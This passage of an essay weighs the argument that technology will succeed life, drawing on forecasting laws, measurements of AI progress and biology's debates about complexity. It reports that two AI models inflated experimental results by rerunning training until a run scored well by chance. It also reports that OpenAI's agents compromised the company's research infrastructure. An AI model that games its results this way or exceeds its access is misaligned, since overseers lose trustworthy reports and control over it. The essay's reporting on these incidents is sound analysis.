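The two laws have different implications for the succession argument. Under Moore's law, technology improves as time passes, whatever anyone does, but under Wright's law it improves because people keep making it and would stop improving if they stopped.

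Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both laws in 2013, along with several others, on 62 technologies that included chemicals, solar panels and computer hardware. They fitted each law to the early part of a record and used it to predict the rest. Wright's law predicted best, and Moore's did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. If *x* grows as *e* to the power *gt*, the cost under Wright's law falls as *e* to the power −*wgt*, which is Moore's law.

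The Second World War helped to separate the effects of production experience and the passage of time on costs, because governments then ordered aircraft and ships for reasons that had little to do with falling prices. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer concluded in 2022 that each had contributed about half of the fall in costs. So technology improves partly by itself and partly because more units are produced.

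Farmer, who had forecast artificial life in 1990, and Lafond also asked in 2016 how far ahead such trends can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift and tested this on 53 technologies. In a simple version of their model, a forecast τ years ahead from *m* years of data has an error whose variance grows as

τ + τ²/m.

With twenty years of data, this gives 15 for a ten-year forecast and 600 for a hundred-year forecast, so the typical error, in logarithms, is about 6.3 times as large for the longer one. If the ten-year forecast is usually wrong by a factor of 2, the hundred-year forecast is usually wrong by a factor of about 80. That is a serious problem for Kurzweil's forecast of a century of progress, even if the trend never breaks.

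Technologies also improve at very different rates, so technology has no single speed to compare with that of biological evolution. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, while the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for more than a century without a lasting fall.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The most watched measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which they call the system's time horizon. A system with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

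*Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026) reports that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

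Doubling every 3.6 months is a rate of 2.3 million darwins, almost seven times the rate for chips. But making a task ten times longer doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since 2024, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

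The type of task matters more. METR's November update included work that calls for judgement, and the models did much worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but training one to choose a research direction is harder when nobody will know for months whether the choice was good.

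In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated that the best models in September should have been able to complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80 per cent reliability. On the companies' own work, the equivalent figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the gap may come from vague or impossible requests, which benchmark designers remove. But real work contains such requests, so time horizons probably overstate how much of an ordinary job AI can do unaided. They are better evidence that AI is improving fast than of how capable it is now.

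### How much of AI does AI design?

Good's intelligence explosion requires recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI systems. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of this design work.

In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running programs.) In May the agents' total was still below the human total. Researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, though they also had much more computing power than the year before.

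The agents have also become more independent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the share of tasks they completed without human help rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rise from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

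People still chose what the agents worked on. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In November the company said that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

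This limits how much the agents can speed up research as a whole. Suppose they do three quarters of the work ten times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of its former time, so it goes about three times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only four times as fast until they learned to do the remaining quarter.

Direct measurements of the speed-up are still scarce. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This is a large gain from switching models, but the study covered only one task, with a result that is easy to check. Another METR study suggested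 that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the published version is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge the evidence.

Faster research should eventually make models improve faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, compared how well 13 OpenAI models predicted company code they had not been trained on. The prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. We would expect this if AI had started to speed up its own development, but more computing power or better data could produce the same curve, and the fast period has lasted less than a year.

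*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could make a discovery on their own. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and instructions to invent a better training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training down. Fable 5's technique didn't work.

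Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person therefore has to check everything these models report, which reduces the time they save. Newer models, which had probably seen the human method during training, did better but still could not fully match it. They had trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out.

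*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a broader test, in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both pieces of research. These tests covered only a few projects and models, and the models are improving quickly, so the results could soon be out of date. At the end of 2026, AI was doing much of the work of designing AI, while people made most of the important choices.

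### Does the faster system dominate?

Even if premise 2 is true for the technologies that matter, it doesn't follow that those technologies will become dominant. Bacteria are a good test of this. In 2016 Michael Baym and colleagues built a giant dish with stripes of increasingly strong antibiotic and filmed *E. coli* spreading across it. In less than two weeks the bacteria evolved to survive a dose a thousand times as high as the one that had stopped their ancestors. That is around 200 million darwins, several hundred times the rate for computer chips. As Gingerich would have warned, measuring over such a short interval inflates the bacteria's rate. But if evolving faster were enough to become dominant, bacteria should have replaced everything else long ago.

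Mammals have lived among bacteria for more than 200 million years. Most bacteria do not compete with mammals, and many live inside mammals and help digest their food. Where the two do conflict, the speed of bacterial evolution matters, and drug-resistant infections kill more than a million people a year. But mammals can also respond much faster than they evolve. During an infection, the cells that make antibodies mutate and compete, and the best ones multiply within days.

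People can also respond to machines without waiting for their genes to change. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted one class of models further, and their share of computing power fell by 59 per cent in a week. The company could still stop its machines. But it reported that researchers had moved other models onto the idle chips, which made up for about 85 per cent of the decline, so restricting one class of models did little to reduce the total amount of work.

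The best biological evidence for the succession argument is people's effect on large animals. Hunters' weapons improved much faster than mammoths could evolve defences, and people and livestock later took over much of the land. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that the mass of wild mammals had fallen to about a sixth of what it was before people spread around the world. This shows that a rapidly changing culture can displace slower-evolving competitors when both need the same land or one eats the other. However, climate change probably contributed to some of the extinctions, and some animals survived because they were useful to people.

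Bar-On and colleagues' figures also show how little mass has to do with speed or control. They measured living things by the carbon they contain, in billions of tonnes:

| Group | Carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| People | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Plants make up by far the largest share of biomass, although many trees take decades to reproduce. Bacteria outweigh mammals about 400 times. People make up about 0.01 per cent of biomass and weigh less in total than their livestock, but they have more control over the rest of life than any other species.

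Technology has already caught up with life in mass. Emily Elhacham and colleagues calculated in 2020 that everything people had made and were still using weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly as much as all living things without their water. In 1900 it weighed only about 3 per cent as much as living things, and its mass had doubled about every twenty years since. If the water in living things is included, technology doesn't catch up until about 2037.

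However, most of this mass is concrete, gravel, sand and brick. Metals make up only a few per cent, and computer chips a negligible amount. The heaviest materials are among the slowest-changing technologies, so even within technology, speed of change does not predict dominance by mass. Things like gravel roads also don't compete for control. Life is still ahead on energy. Plants and plankton store well over 100 terawatts in new growth, while human industry and transport use about 20.

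Technology does worst on the ability to persist alone. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers, who need mines, roads, power stations and trained people. Butler's treatise claimed that people would be dead in six weeks without their tools. Most of the tools would probably stop working in about the same time without people, as fuel ran out and breakdowns went unrepaired.

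AI has not yet removed this dependence even in office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Models will probably meet that standard well before machines can run a mine or repair a power line without people. Copying an AI system takes minutes, but building a new chip factory still takes several years.

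## Does life become more complex over time? The dispute from 1988 to 2025

People who call machines the next step in evolution usually have in mind a series from bacteria to animals to people. Each stage looks more complex than the last, so they expect something still more complex to follow people. Biologists mostly accept that today's most complex organisms are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, but they disagree about the cause. If something pushes lineages towards complexity, it may continue to do so. But if the rise is a side effect of life having started out simple, the series is very little evidence of what comes next.

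### Gould's random walk

In 1970, the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the evolution of most major groups as a history of "mechanical improvement", but he later thought the increase in complexity was a side effect. In *Trends as changes in variance* (1988), he argued that people who see a trend have often watched only the extreme cases and missed a change in the spread. For example, season batting averages of .400 disappeared from major league baseball in the 1940s. He thought this happened because play had improved and players had become more alike, which made both very high and very low averages rare, and not because batting had declined.

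The variation among species can also increase. Three times, a few small floating foraminifera, which are single-celled organisms with shells, gave rise to many more species. Each time the maximum size increased, but Gould thought this was only because the founding species were small and their descendants varied in size.

In *Full House* (1996), Gould applied the same reasoning to complexity. Life had to begin close to the simplest form that can live, so lineages had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler. He compared them to a drunkard staggering along a pavement with a bar wall on one side. The drunkard can't pass through the wall, so his random steps lead away from it.

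Suppose complexity is a whole number that cannot fall below zero. At each step a lineage goes up or down by one with equal probability, except that a lineage at zero can only go up. After *n* steps the average is about √(2*n*/π), which is 8 after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. The average rises even though a lineage above zero is always as likely to fall as to rise. If a thousand lineages do this for 10,000 steps, the highest will usually be above 300, while about 90 will still be within ten steps of zero.

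The average also rises more and more slowly, taking 100 steps to reach 8 and 400 to reach 16. A random walk therefore doesn't support Kurzweil's claim that evolution speeds up. It also doesn't predict that anything will be replaced. Some lineage will probably become more complex than any before it, but the model can't be used to predict which one, and the simplest lineages continue as before.

Gould also argued that selection fits organisms to local conditions, which change more or less at random over geological time. The woolly mammoth was better suited to the cold than a modern elephant would be, but it was not a better elephant in general. In *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond separates this from Gould's random-walk argument.

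According to *The Accidental Creationist* (Beliefnet, 2002), written by a critic of Gould, in 1989 Gould would not even grant that complexity had tended to grow. By 1996 he accepted that maximum complexity had risen, and perhaps the average too. But he denied that this was progress, and in *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001) he pointed out that much of evolution makes organisms simpler.

### How to tell a push from a spread

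Gould had shown that complexity could rise without a push, but not that it had done so. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea, 1996), the biologist Daniel McShea proposed a way to find out. He defined complexity as the number of different kinds of parts or interactions in a system, whether or not they do anything useful. By this definition, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. McShea left usefulness out because defining complexity by what impressive organisms can do would automatically rank humans as the most complex.

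Even this narrow definition covers four things: kinds of parts, kinds of interactions, levels of parts within wholes, and levels of control during an organism's development. A trilobite might have fewer kinds of parts than a person but more interactions among them. McShea doubted that anyone could combine the four into a useful overall score.

A trend is driven if lineages tend to move in its direction, and passive if they spread at random from a lower limit. A passive trend can still involve selection. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, explains that a trend is also passive when different forces push different lineages in different directions.

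If something pushes every lineage towards greater complexity, the complexity of a group's simplest species should rise, at least while the number of species is growing. If it doesn't rise, there could still be a push, because a weak one can leave some lineages behind. So the survival of bacteria doesn't prove Gould right.

Comparing ancestors with their descendants is more direct. If 16 of 20 descendants are more complex than their ancestors, there is probably a push toward complexity, because a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 throws only about six times in a thousand. But *Evolutionary Trends* warns that under either kind of trend, the descendants of a very simple ancestor will probably be more complex than it was, so the ancestors must not be too simple.

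McShea also proposed looking at skew. In a passive trend, the lower limit makes the whole distribution lopsided, with many simple species and a long tail of complex ones. A subgroup that arose far out in the tail never meets the limit, so it should spread evenly in both directions. If the subgroup is lopsided too, the trend is probably driven. A trend can also be partly passive and partly driven, and *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) used skew to estimate the share of each.

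McShea reviewed what palaeontologists had measured in animals over the past 540 million years:

| Trait | What happened | Likely kind of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Types of cell, all animals | Maximum rose, perhaps mostly early; minimum stayed the same | Either |
| Types of leg, aquatic arthropods | Average rose for about half the period, then levelled off; minimum rose for a time | Driven |
| Differences between vertebrae | Greater in mammals than in fish; no bias towards increase | Passive |
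| Folding of the seams in ammonite shells | Average rose, then fell slightly | Disputed |
| Share of corals living in colonies | Fell | None upwards |

Even the counts of cell types are uncertain. Biologists have studied vertebrates, especially people, much more closely than other animals, so they have probably noticed subtler differences between vertebrate cells. McShea found no reliable evidence that people are exceptionally complex overall. The human brain surely is, but so are the feathery tentacles of some marine worms, and nobody knows how to compare the two. He concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism".

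The change in arthropod legs is the best candidate for a driven trend, but it stopped more than 200 million years ago. Even a driven trend can reach a limit, so its past direction is weak evidence about its future.

### Mammals' backbones

Backbones suit this kind of research because they consist of repeated parts. A fish's vertebrae are much alike, whereas a horse's differ a great deal. But when McShea compared mammals with stand-ins for their ancestors, he found that increases and decreases in complexity were equally common. This did not explain how mammals first came to have such varied backbones.

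To find out, Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, took 15 measurements of each vertebra in 35 living mammals and 15 fossil relatives of mammals. They then compared seven models of how the differences could have evolved, including Gould's random walk and a steady upward trend. Most of the others used the equation

d*x* = α(θ − *x*)d*t* + σd*B*,

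where *x* is the complexity of the backbone, θ is a value that the lineage is drawn towards, α is the strength of the pull, and σd*B* is random change. If α is zero, only the random walk is left. Otherwise the expected distance from θ halves at regular intervals, and a lineage that has arrived tends to stay nearby.

In the best model, θ rose twice. It rose sharply about 260 million years ago with the cynodonts, a group that includes mammals and their closest extinct relatives, and by a smaller amount in the Cretaceous with the group that now includes horses, mice and people. This model received 89 per cent of the statistical support for complexity, while the random walk and the steady trend ranked last. The values of θ also lay within the range of the animals measured, so the lineages were not still evolving towards a much higher value.

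Jones and colleagues suggest that stamina was the advantage. A lizard uses the same trunk muscles to run and to breathe, so it has trouble doing both at once. A muscular diaphragm solved this problem for mammals and may have freed different parts of the backbone to specialise. Among living mammals, those with higher body temperatures have more complex backbones, but temperature accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers studied only 15 fossil animals and left out whales, whose vertebrae have become more uniform again.

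So Gould's random walk does not explain this trait. It could still be right for life as a whole, because strong causes can drive different groups in opposite directions, as happened with whales and horses. *Evolutionary Trends* describes how driven trends within groups can add up to a passive trend overall. To predict the next rise, we would need to know the particular advantage behind it. For cynodonts, that advantage may have been breathing while running.

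### Parts that drift apart

McShea later argued, with the philosopher Robert Brandon, that evolution does tend towards complexity, though not because of selection. Their book *Biology's First Law* (2010) starts from the fact that similar parts suffer different accidents. The pickets of a new fence are identical, but after some years one has lost its paint and another has a crack. In *Recent Research*, McShea sums up the idea as "In evolution, complexity is easy."

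Suppose two vertebrae start at the same length, and each randomly grows or shrinks by 0.01 millimetres every generation. After 10,000 generations, each will typically have changed by 1 millimetre, and their lengths will typically differ by about 1.4 millimetres. With many vertebrae, random changes increase their variety more often than they reduce it, because there are more ways to differ than to match.

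Some scientists reply that this describes only growing disorder. This dispute is partly about words, because McShea and Brandon mean complexity of structure, regardless of function. A more serious limitation is that their law applies only when nothing prevents the parts from diverging. Selection often does, since an animal with legs of four different lengths would struggle to walk. In the study of mammals' backbones, a steady upward trend fitted worst of all, so any such tendency must have been weak compared with whatever kept the vertebrae from diverging.

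The tendency is usually even weaker in technology. Factories inspect bolts to keep them identical, and computers copy files exactly. Machines may well become more complex, but engineers will have to add most of the complexity on purpose.

### Does the random walk leave out selection?

A common objection to Gould, made in *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, is that extra parts use an organism's energy, so they will last only if they bring at least an equal benefit. This is true, but Gould can accept it, because his walk requires only that selection favour more complexity about as often as it favours less.

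Ekstig (2014), in *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans*, objects that most species hardly change for millions of years, whereas the drunkard in Gould's analogy never stops staggering. But Gould and Niles Eldredge had proposed in 1972 that species stay much the same for most of their existence and change mainly when new ones split off. A random walk can include long pauses, with its steps occurring when species split.

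Ekstig's own theory is that competitors surround species of middling complexity and keep them there, while the most complex species have room to become more complex. This could explain why bacteria and people coexist. Ekstig then infers that the latest species to emerge will be the most complex, and that this is the human species. But hundreds of species of cichlid fish have evolved in Lake Victoria within roughly the past 15,000 years, long after people appeared, and nobody thinks they are more complex than people.

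Desmond objects more convincingly that Gould's model is not a neutral starting point. A thousand genes with two versions each can combine in about 10³⁰¹ ways, so lineages trying combinations at random would explore almost none of them. The walk needs selection to find workable organisms, and it also needs selection for and against complexity to balance, which nobody has shown. A probability of one half is as much a guess as two thirds, so we shouldn't assume either without measurements.

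### Arms races and new ways to evolve

Richard Dawkins reviewed *Full House* in *Human chauvinism* (1997). He agreed that it is vain to measure progress by complexity or by closeness to people, but thought Gould had missed a better definition. For Dawkins, a lineage makes progress if it accumulates features that work together to adapt it to its way of life.

On this definition, arms races produce progress. Faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which favour faster cheetahs. Both become better built for running, though the cheetahs may catch no more gazelles than before. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* treats this as local progress. It also includes what the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij called escalation, as when shellfish evolve thicker shells against crabs with stronger claws.

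Dawkins and Gould disagreed less about selection than their quarrels suggest. Sterelny, in *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, notes that both thought complicated adaptations normally come from long series of small changes, because large random ones are almost always disastrous. A horse that suddenly grew a horn would also need a stronger skull and neck to carry it. Dawkins was right that a random walk can't build complicated adaptations, but that doesn't mean life as a whole has one direction. Gazelles become faster and tapeworms lose their guts, and both changes count as progress by Dawkins's definition.

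If arms races made organisms better at surviving in general, later species might last longer than earlier ones. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 20 Summary*, from an evolution textbook, reports no clear evidence of such a trend. Dawkins could answer that the rivals have improved too. His kind of progress would then be compatible with this finding, but it would be a poor basis for predicting displacement, since an arms race can go on for millions of years without either side displacing the other.

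His other argument, based partly on a computer program, concerned the capacity to evolve. Dawkins's "biomorphs" are branching figures that a program draws from a short list of numbers, which serve as genes. A person chooses one figure to breed from, and its offspring vary slightly. The program could draw only a few shapes until Dawkins added genes for features such as segments. *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* describes a later program, Arthromorphs, in which such "watershed" changes happened without a programmer adding them. Dawkins thought that real watersheds, such as bodies with many cells, had opened up new kinds of evolution in the same way. This is probably the best case for a direction in evolution, because a lineage that evolves more readily can leave more descendant species.

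It also partly answers Gould's argument about random environments. In *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility*, a simulated population adapts to surroundings that change at random, and its capacity to evolve still increases, because the ability to keep up with change is useful whichever way the surroundings change. The capacity increases without limit only if the surroundings are highly changeable. Technology may well have a greater capacity to evolve than life, but as the case of bacteria showed, that would not be enough to make it dominant.

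### Convergence

Gould had also argued, in *Wonderful Life* (1989), that if we could replay the history of life from an early point, humans would almost certainly not appear. He relied partly on the fossil research of the British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Bats and toothed whales both find prey by echoes, and ants and people both farm. Crows, apes and dolphins are all clever, though their last common ancestor was not. Conway Morris argued that if there are only a few good ways to live, evolution will keep producing them, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

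Convergence shows that Gould's random walk leaves something out. But counting the times a trait evolved is an unreliable way to estimate its probability, because we have no list of the times it could have evolved but didn't. Crow-like intelligence has evolved several times, but language and complex technology only once that we know of. New Zealand had almost no land mammals except bats for millions of years, yet its birds never developed complex technology.

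In Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after about 31,500 generations. Zachary Blount and colleagues then replayed evolution on a small scale by restarting that population from frozen samples. Some samples from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, but no earlier ones did, so the ability depended on some previous change that had not been selected for citrate use. One such case can't settle the question for intelligence. But even if intelligence were inevitable, convergence would give reason to expect other lineages to reach it, not to displace those that had not.

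### The major transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry offered a different account of the rise in complexity in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They attributed it to a small number of events that changed how life stores and passes on information:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes |
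| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA and protein |
| Simple cells, such as bacteria | Cells with a nucleus |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-reproducing castes |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language |

In several of these transitions, units that could once reproduce alone became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Future benefits do not easily explain this change, because selection acts on present differences in reproduction. A part that reproduces in a way that harms the others gains an immediate advantage, like a defector in the prisoner's dilemma. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for conditions that remove this advantage. For example, an animal's cells all descend from one fertilised egg, so a skin cell passes on nearly the same genes by helping the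 body reproduce as it would by reproducing itself. Cancer cells multiply and harm the body, but their line normally ends when the body dies.

A transition can also become hard to undo. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. This may explain why complexity sometimes accumulates without anything pushing towards it.

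Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex, and described the increase as "neither universal nor inevitable". They thought bacteria are probably no more complex today than they were two billion years ago. The history of the transitions supports their view, because some transitions happened far more often than others. Multicellular bodies evolved at least two dozen times, but cells with a nucleus seem to have evolved only once, well over a billion years after bacteria appeared.

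McShea complained that the list has no consistent standard of complexity. Some of the transitions combine parts into larger wholes, but the change from RNA to DNA and protein does not. He suspected that the list instead follows an order that leads to people. His objection doesn't weaken the explanations of individual transitions, but it does count against reading the list as a progression with a next step still to come.

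Some writers now suggest that AI could be part of another major transition. If so, the earlier transitions are a poor precedent for the argument that technology will succeed life. Bacteria did not disappear when cells with a nucleus evolved, and the ones that became mitochondria survive as parts of those cells.

### Life histories and the impression of progress

Many biologists still feel that something has been increasing, though they lack good measurements of it. Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025), in *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, suggest that these biologists are right but have been measuring the wrong thing. Life-history theory studies how organisms divide their resources between growth, survival and reproduction. For example, many salmon breed once and die, while the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* can reproduce sexually or asexually and can turn from an adult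 back into an immature form. Veit and colleagues think that such strategies have become more complex since life began, and that this makes evolution seem to have a direction.

They propose a way to measure it. If *Lᵢ* is the share of a population's growth that depends on route *i* through the life cycle, and there are *n* routes, the complexity is

*H* = −(Σ *Lᵢ* log *Lᵢ*)/*n*.

With natural logarithms, the measure correctly scores two equally important routes higher (0.35) than two routes with shares of 90 and 10 per cent (0.16). But four equal routes also score 0.35, and eight score only 0.26, although Veit and colleagues say that more routes should mean more complexity. Not dividing by *n* would correct this.

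The larger problem is a lack of evidence. Veit and colleagues have not yet applied the measure to the large databases of plant and animal populations that they recommend, and they acknowledge that strategies often become simpler, as when long-lived plants evolve into annuals. This kind of complexity also seems unlikely to explain why people see evolution as leading to themselves, since a strawberry plant, which reproduces by both seeds and runners, might well score higher than a person.

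### When the more complex group does take over

Sometimes a more complex group does largely replace a simpler one. Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies. In one group, the cheilostomes, the members of a colony are more closely connected than in an older group, the cyclostomes. McShea cites research showing that cheilostomes have largely replaced cyclostomes, which made bryozoan colonies more closely connected on average.

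Fossils preserve the contests, because one colony can grow over another. Frank McKinney found in 1995 that cheilostomes had won about two thirds of their contests with cyclostomes over the past hundred million years, with no sign that their advantage was growing. Cyclostomes still exist but are much less common than they were.

The two groups were competing for the same patches of rock. Mammals' complicated backbones, by contrast, did not displace fish from the sea. A driven trend towards complexity in machines would therefore not be a reason to expect them to displace people, unless the two were also competing for something scarce and complexity helped the machines win it.

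## Proposed laws and purposes of nature, 2001–2025

Biologists who debate complexity mostly look for its causes among organisms. Since 2001 a few scientists and philosophers have looked for a broader law of nature that gives stars, cells and machines the same direction. Such a law would support the succession argument, because a trend that began before life could continue after it. But each proposal is useful only if it makes a prediction that observations could contradict.

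### Energy per kilogram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed a measure in his book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) that applies to almost anything. It is the energy passing through a system each second, divided by the system's mass, and he calls it energy rate density. He predicts that the most organised systems to appear at each stage of cosmic history will have higher values than those that came before. Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, gives values that come to the following in watts per kilogram:

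| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.1 to 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| Jumbo jet | 2,700 |

The Sun is powerful, but it is so heavy that a kilogram of brain uses about 75,000 times as much power as a kilogram of Sun. Chaisson thinks each kind of system can have too much energy as well as too little, and he expects something like natural selection to remove those outside the right range. For example, a star with too little energy never ignites, and one with too much explodes.

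The rise Chaisson reports depends on what counts as part of each system. He gets 50 watts per kilogram for society by dividing the world's energy use by the mass of its people. He leaves out buildings and roads, just as he leaves out clothes when he weighs a body. Van Duin (2024), in *What can we learn from a master plot of energy rate*, objects that human bodies do not run on coal or oil, so the mass of the things that use the fuel should count too. By that measure, society uses 0.017 watts per kilogram, less than human body fat (0.2). That figure has fallen from 0.043 in 1900 because the mass of human-made things has grown faster than energy use.

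The figure for the jumbo jet has a similar problem. Chaisson gives the jet 110 megawatts of power and a mass of 180 tonnes, which comes to about 610 watts per kilogram, not 2,700. The 2,700 figure would be about right for the engines alone, since van Duin lists aircraft engines at up to 3,000 watts per kilogram and whole transport aircraft at up to 250.

The ranking can be odd even when everyone agrees on the mass. In van Duin's data, the heart (32) scores higher than the brain (11), fast-growing *E. coli* reach 5,800, and a large hurricane reaches 2,500. A baby scores 3.1 and a twenty-year-old 2.2. Chaisson suggests that more complex activities take more power, so riding a bicycle scores higher than fishing. But by that measure playing chess would be simpler than sawing wood, because it takes hardly more energy than resting.

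Chaisson also writes that "energy is the cause, complexity is the effect". If complexity is measured by energy rate density, it is not a separate effect that energy could cause. Testing the claim would require another measure of complexity, such as McShea's count of different kinds of parts. The claim would not always hold for machines, since an LED lamp is more intricate than an incandescent bulb but uses much less energy for the same light.

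The choice of examples also matters. Some heavy stars reach an energy rate density of 2.5 watts per kilogram, slightly more than a human body, but accounts of cosmic history usually use the Sun as their example because people live near it. Energy rate density is probably best understood as a measure of how intensely active something is. Such activity has increased on Earth, but it isn't the same as complexity.

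### England's driven matter

The physicist Jeremy England tried to derive a direction from established physics instead of inferring one from a graph. He started with entropy, which is roughly a measure of how spread out energy and matter are. Processes that produce a lot of entropy are hard to reverse, which is why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself.

In "Statistical Physics of Self-Replication" (2013), England applied this to things that copy themselves. Suppose a molecule makes copies at a rate *g*, and copies turn back into their ingredients at a rate δ. Each act of copying must then increase the total entropy of the molecule and its surroundings by at least

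*k* ln(*g*/δ),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, the natural unit of entropy. A molecule that copies itself once an hour and reverts about once in four years has a ratio of about 35,000, so the minimum is 10.5 units. Making the copies ten times as durable adds 2.3 units.

This is only a minimum, so it doesn't predict that molecules producing more entropy will outcompete others. A molecule could release ten times as much heat without copying itself any faster, just as a car burns more fuel when driven with the handbrake on.

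England later went further with dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter continually driven by light or another energy source might drift into arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing energy from that source. The reasoning is that the changes that absorb and give off the most energy are the hardest to undo. In 2017, England and colleagues found such arrangements in some computer simulations of reacting chemicals, but other runs settled into ordinary states.

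In 2021 Pavel Chvykov, England and others tested a related theory with small robots that flapped their arms inside a ring. The robots spent most of their time in orderly patterns in which the flapping jostled them least. Such patterns can absorb a lot of energy or only a little, so the experiment did not support a general tendency towards greater energy use.

England's work makes it less surprising that order can form in lifeless matter when energy flows through it, but it doesn't show that life is inevitable. An arrangement that absorbs light well may have no way to pass on an improvement, and natural selection requires heredity.

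### Entropy and the rate at which it rises

By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the universe tends to rise. People sometimes add that life exists to make it rise faster, as though this were part of the same law. Lineweaver (2025), in *Beyond the Second Law*, separates the two ideas. If *S* is the entropy of the universe and *t* is time, the second law is

d*S*/d*t* ≥ 0,

while the separate hypothesis is that there is a tendency for

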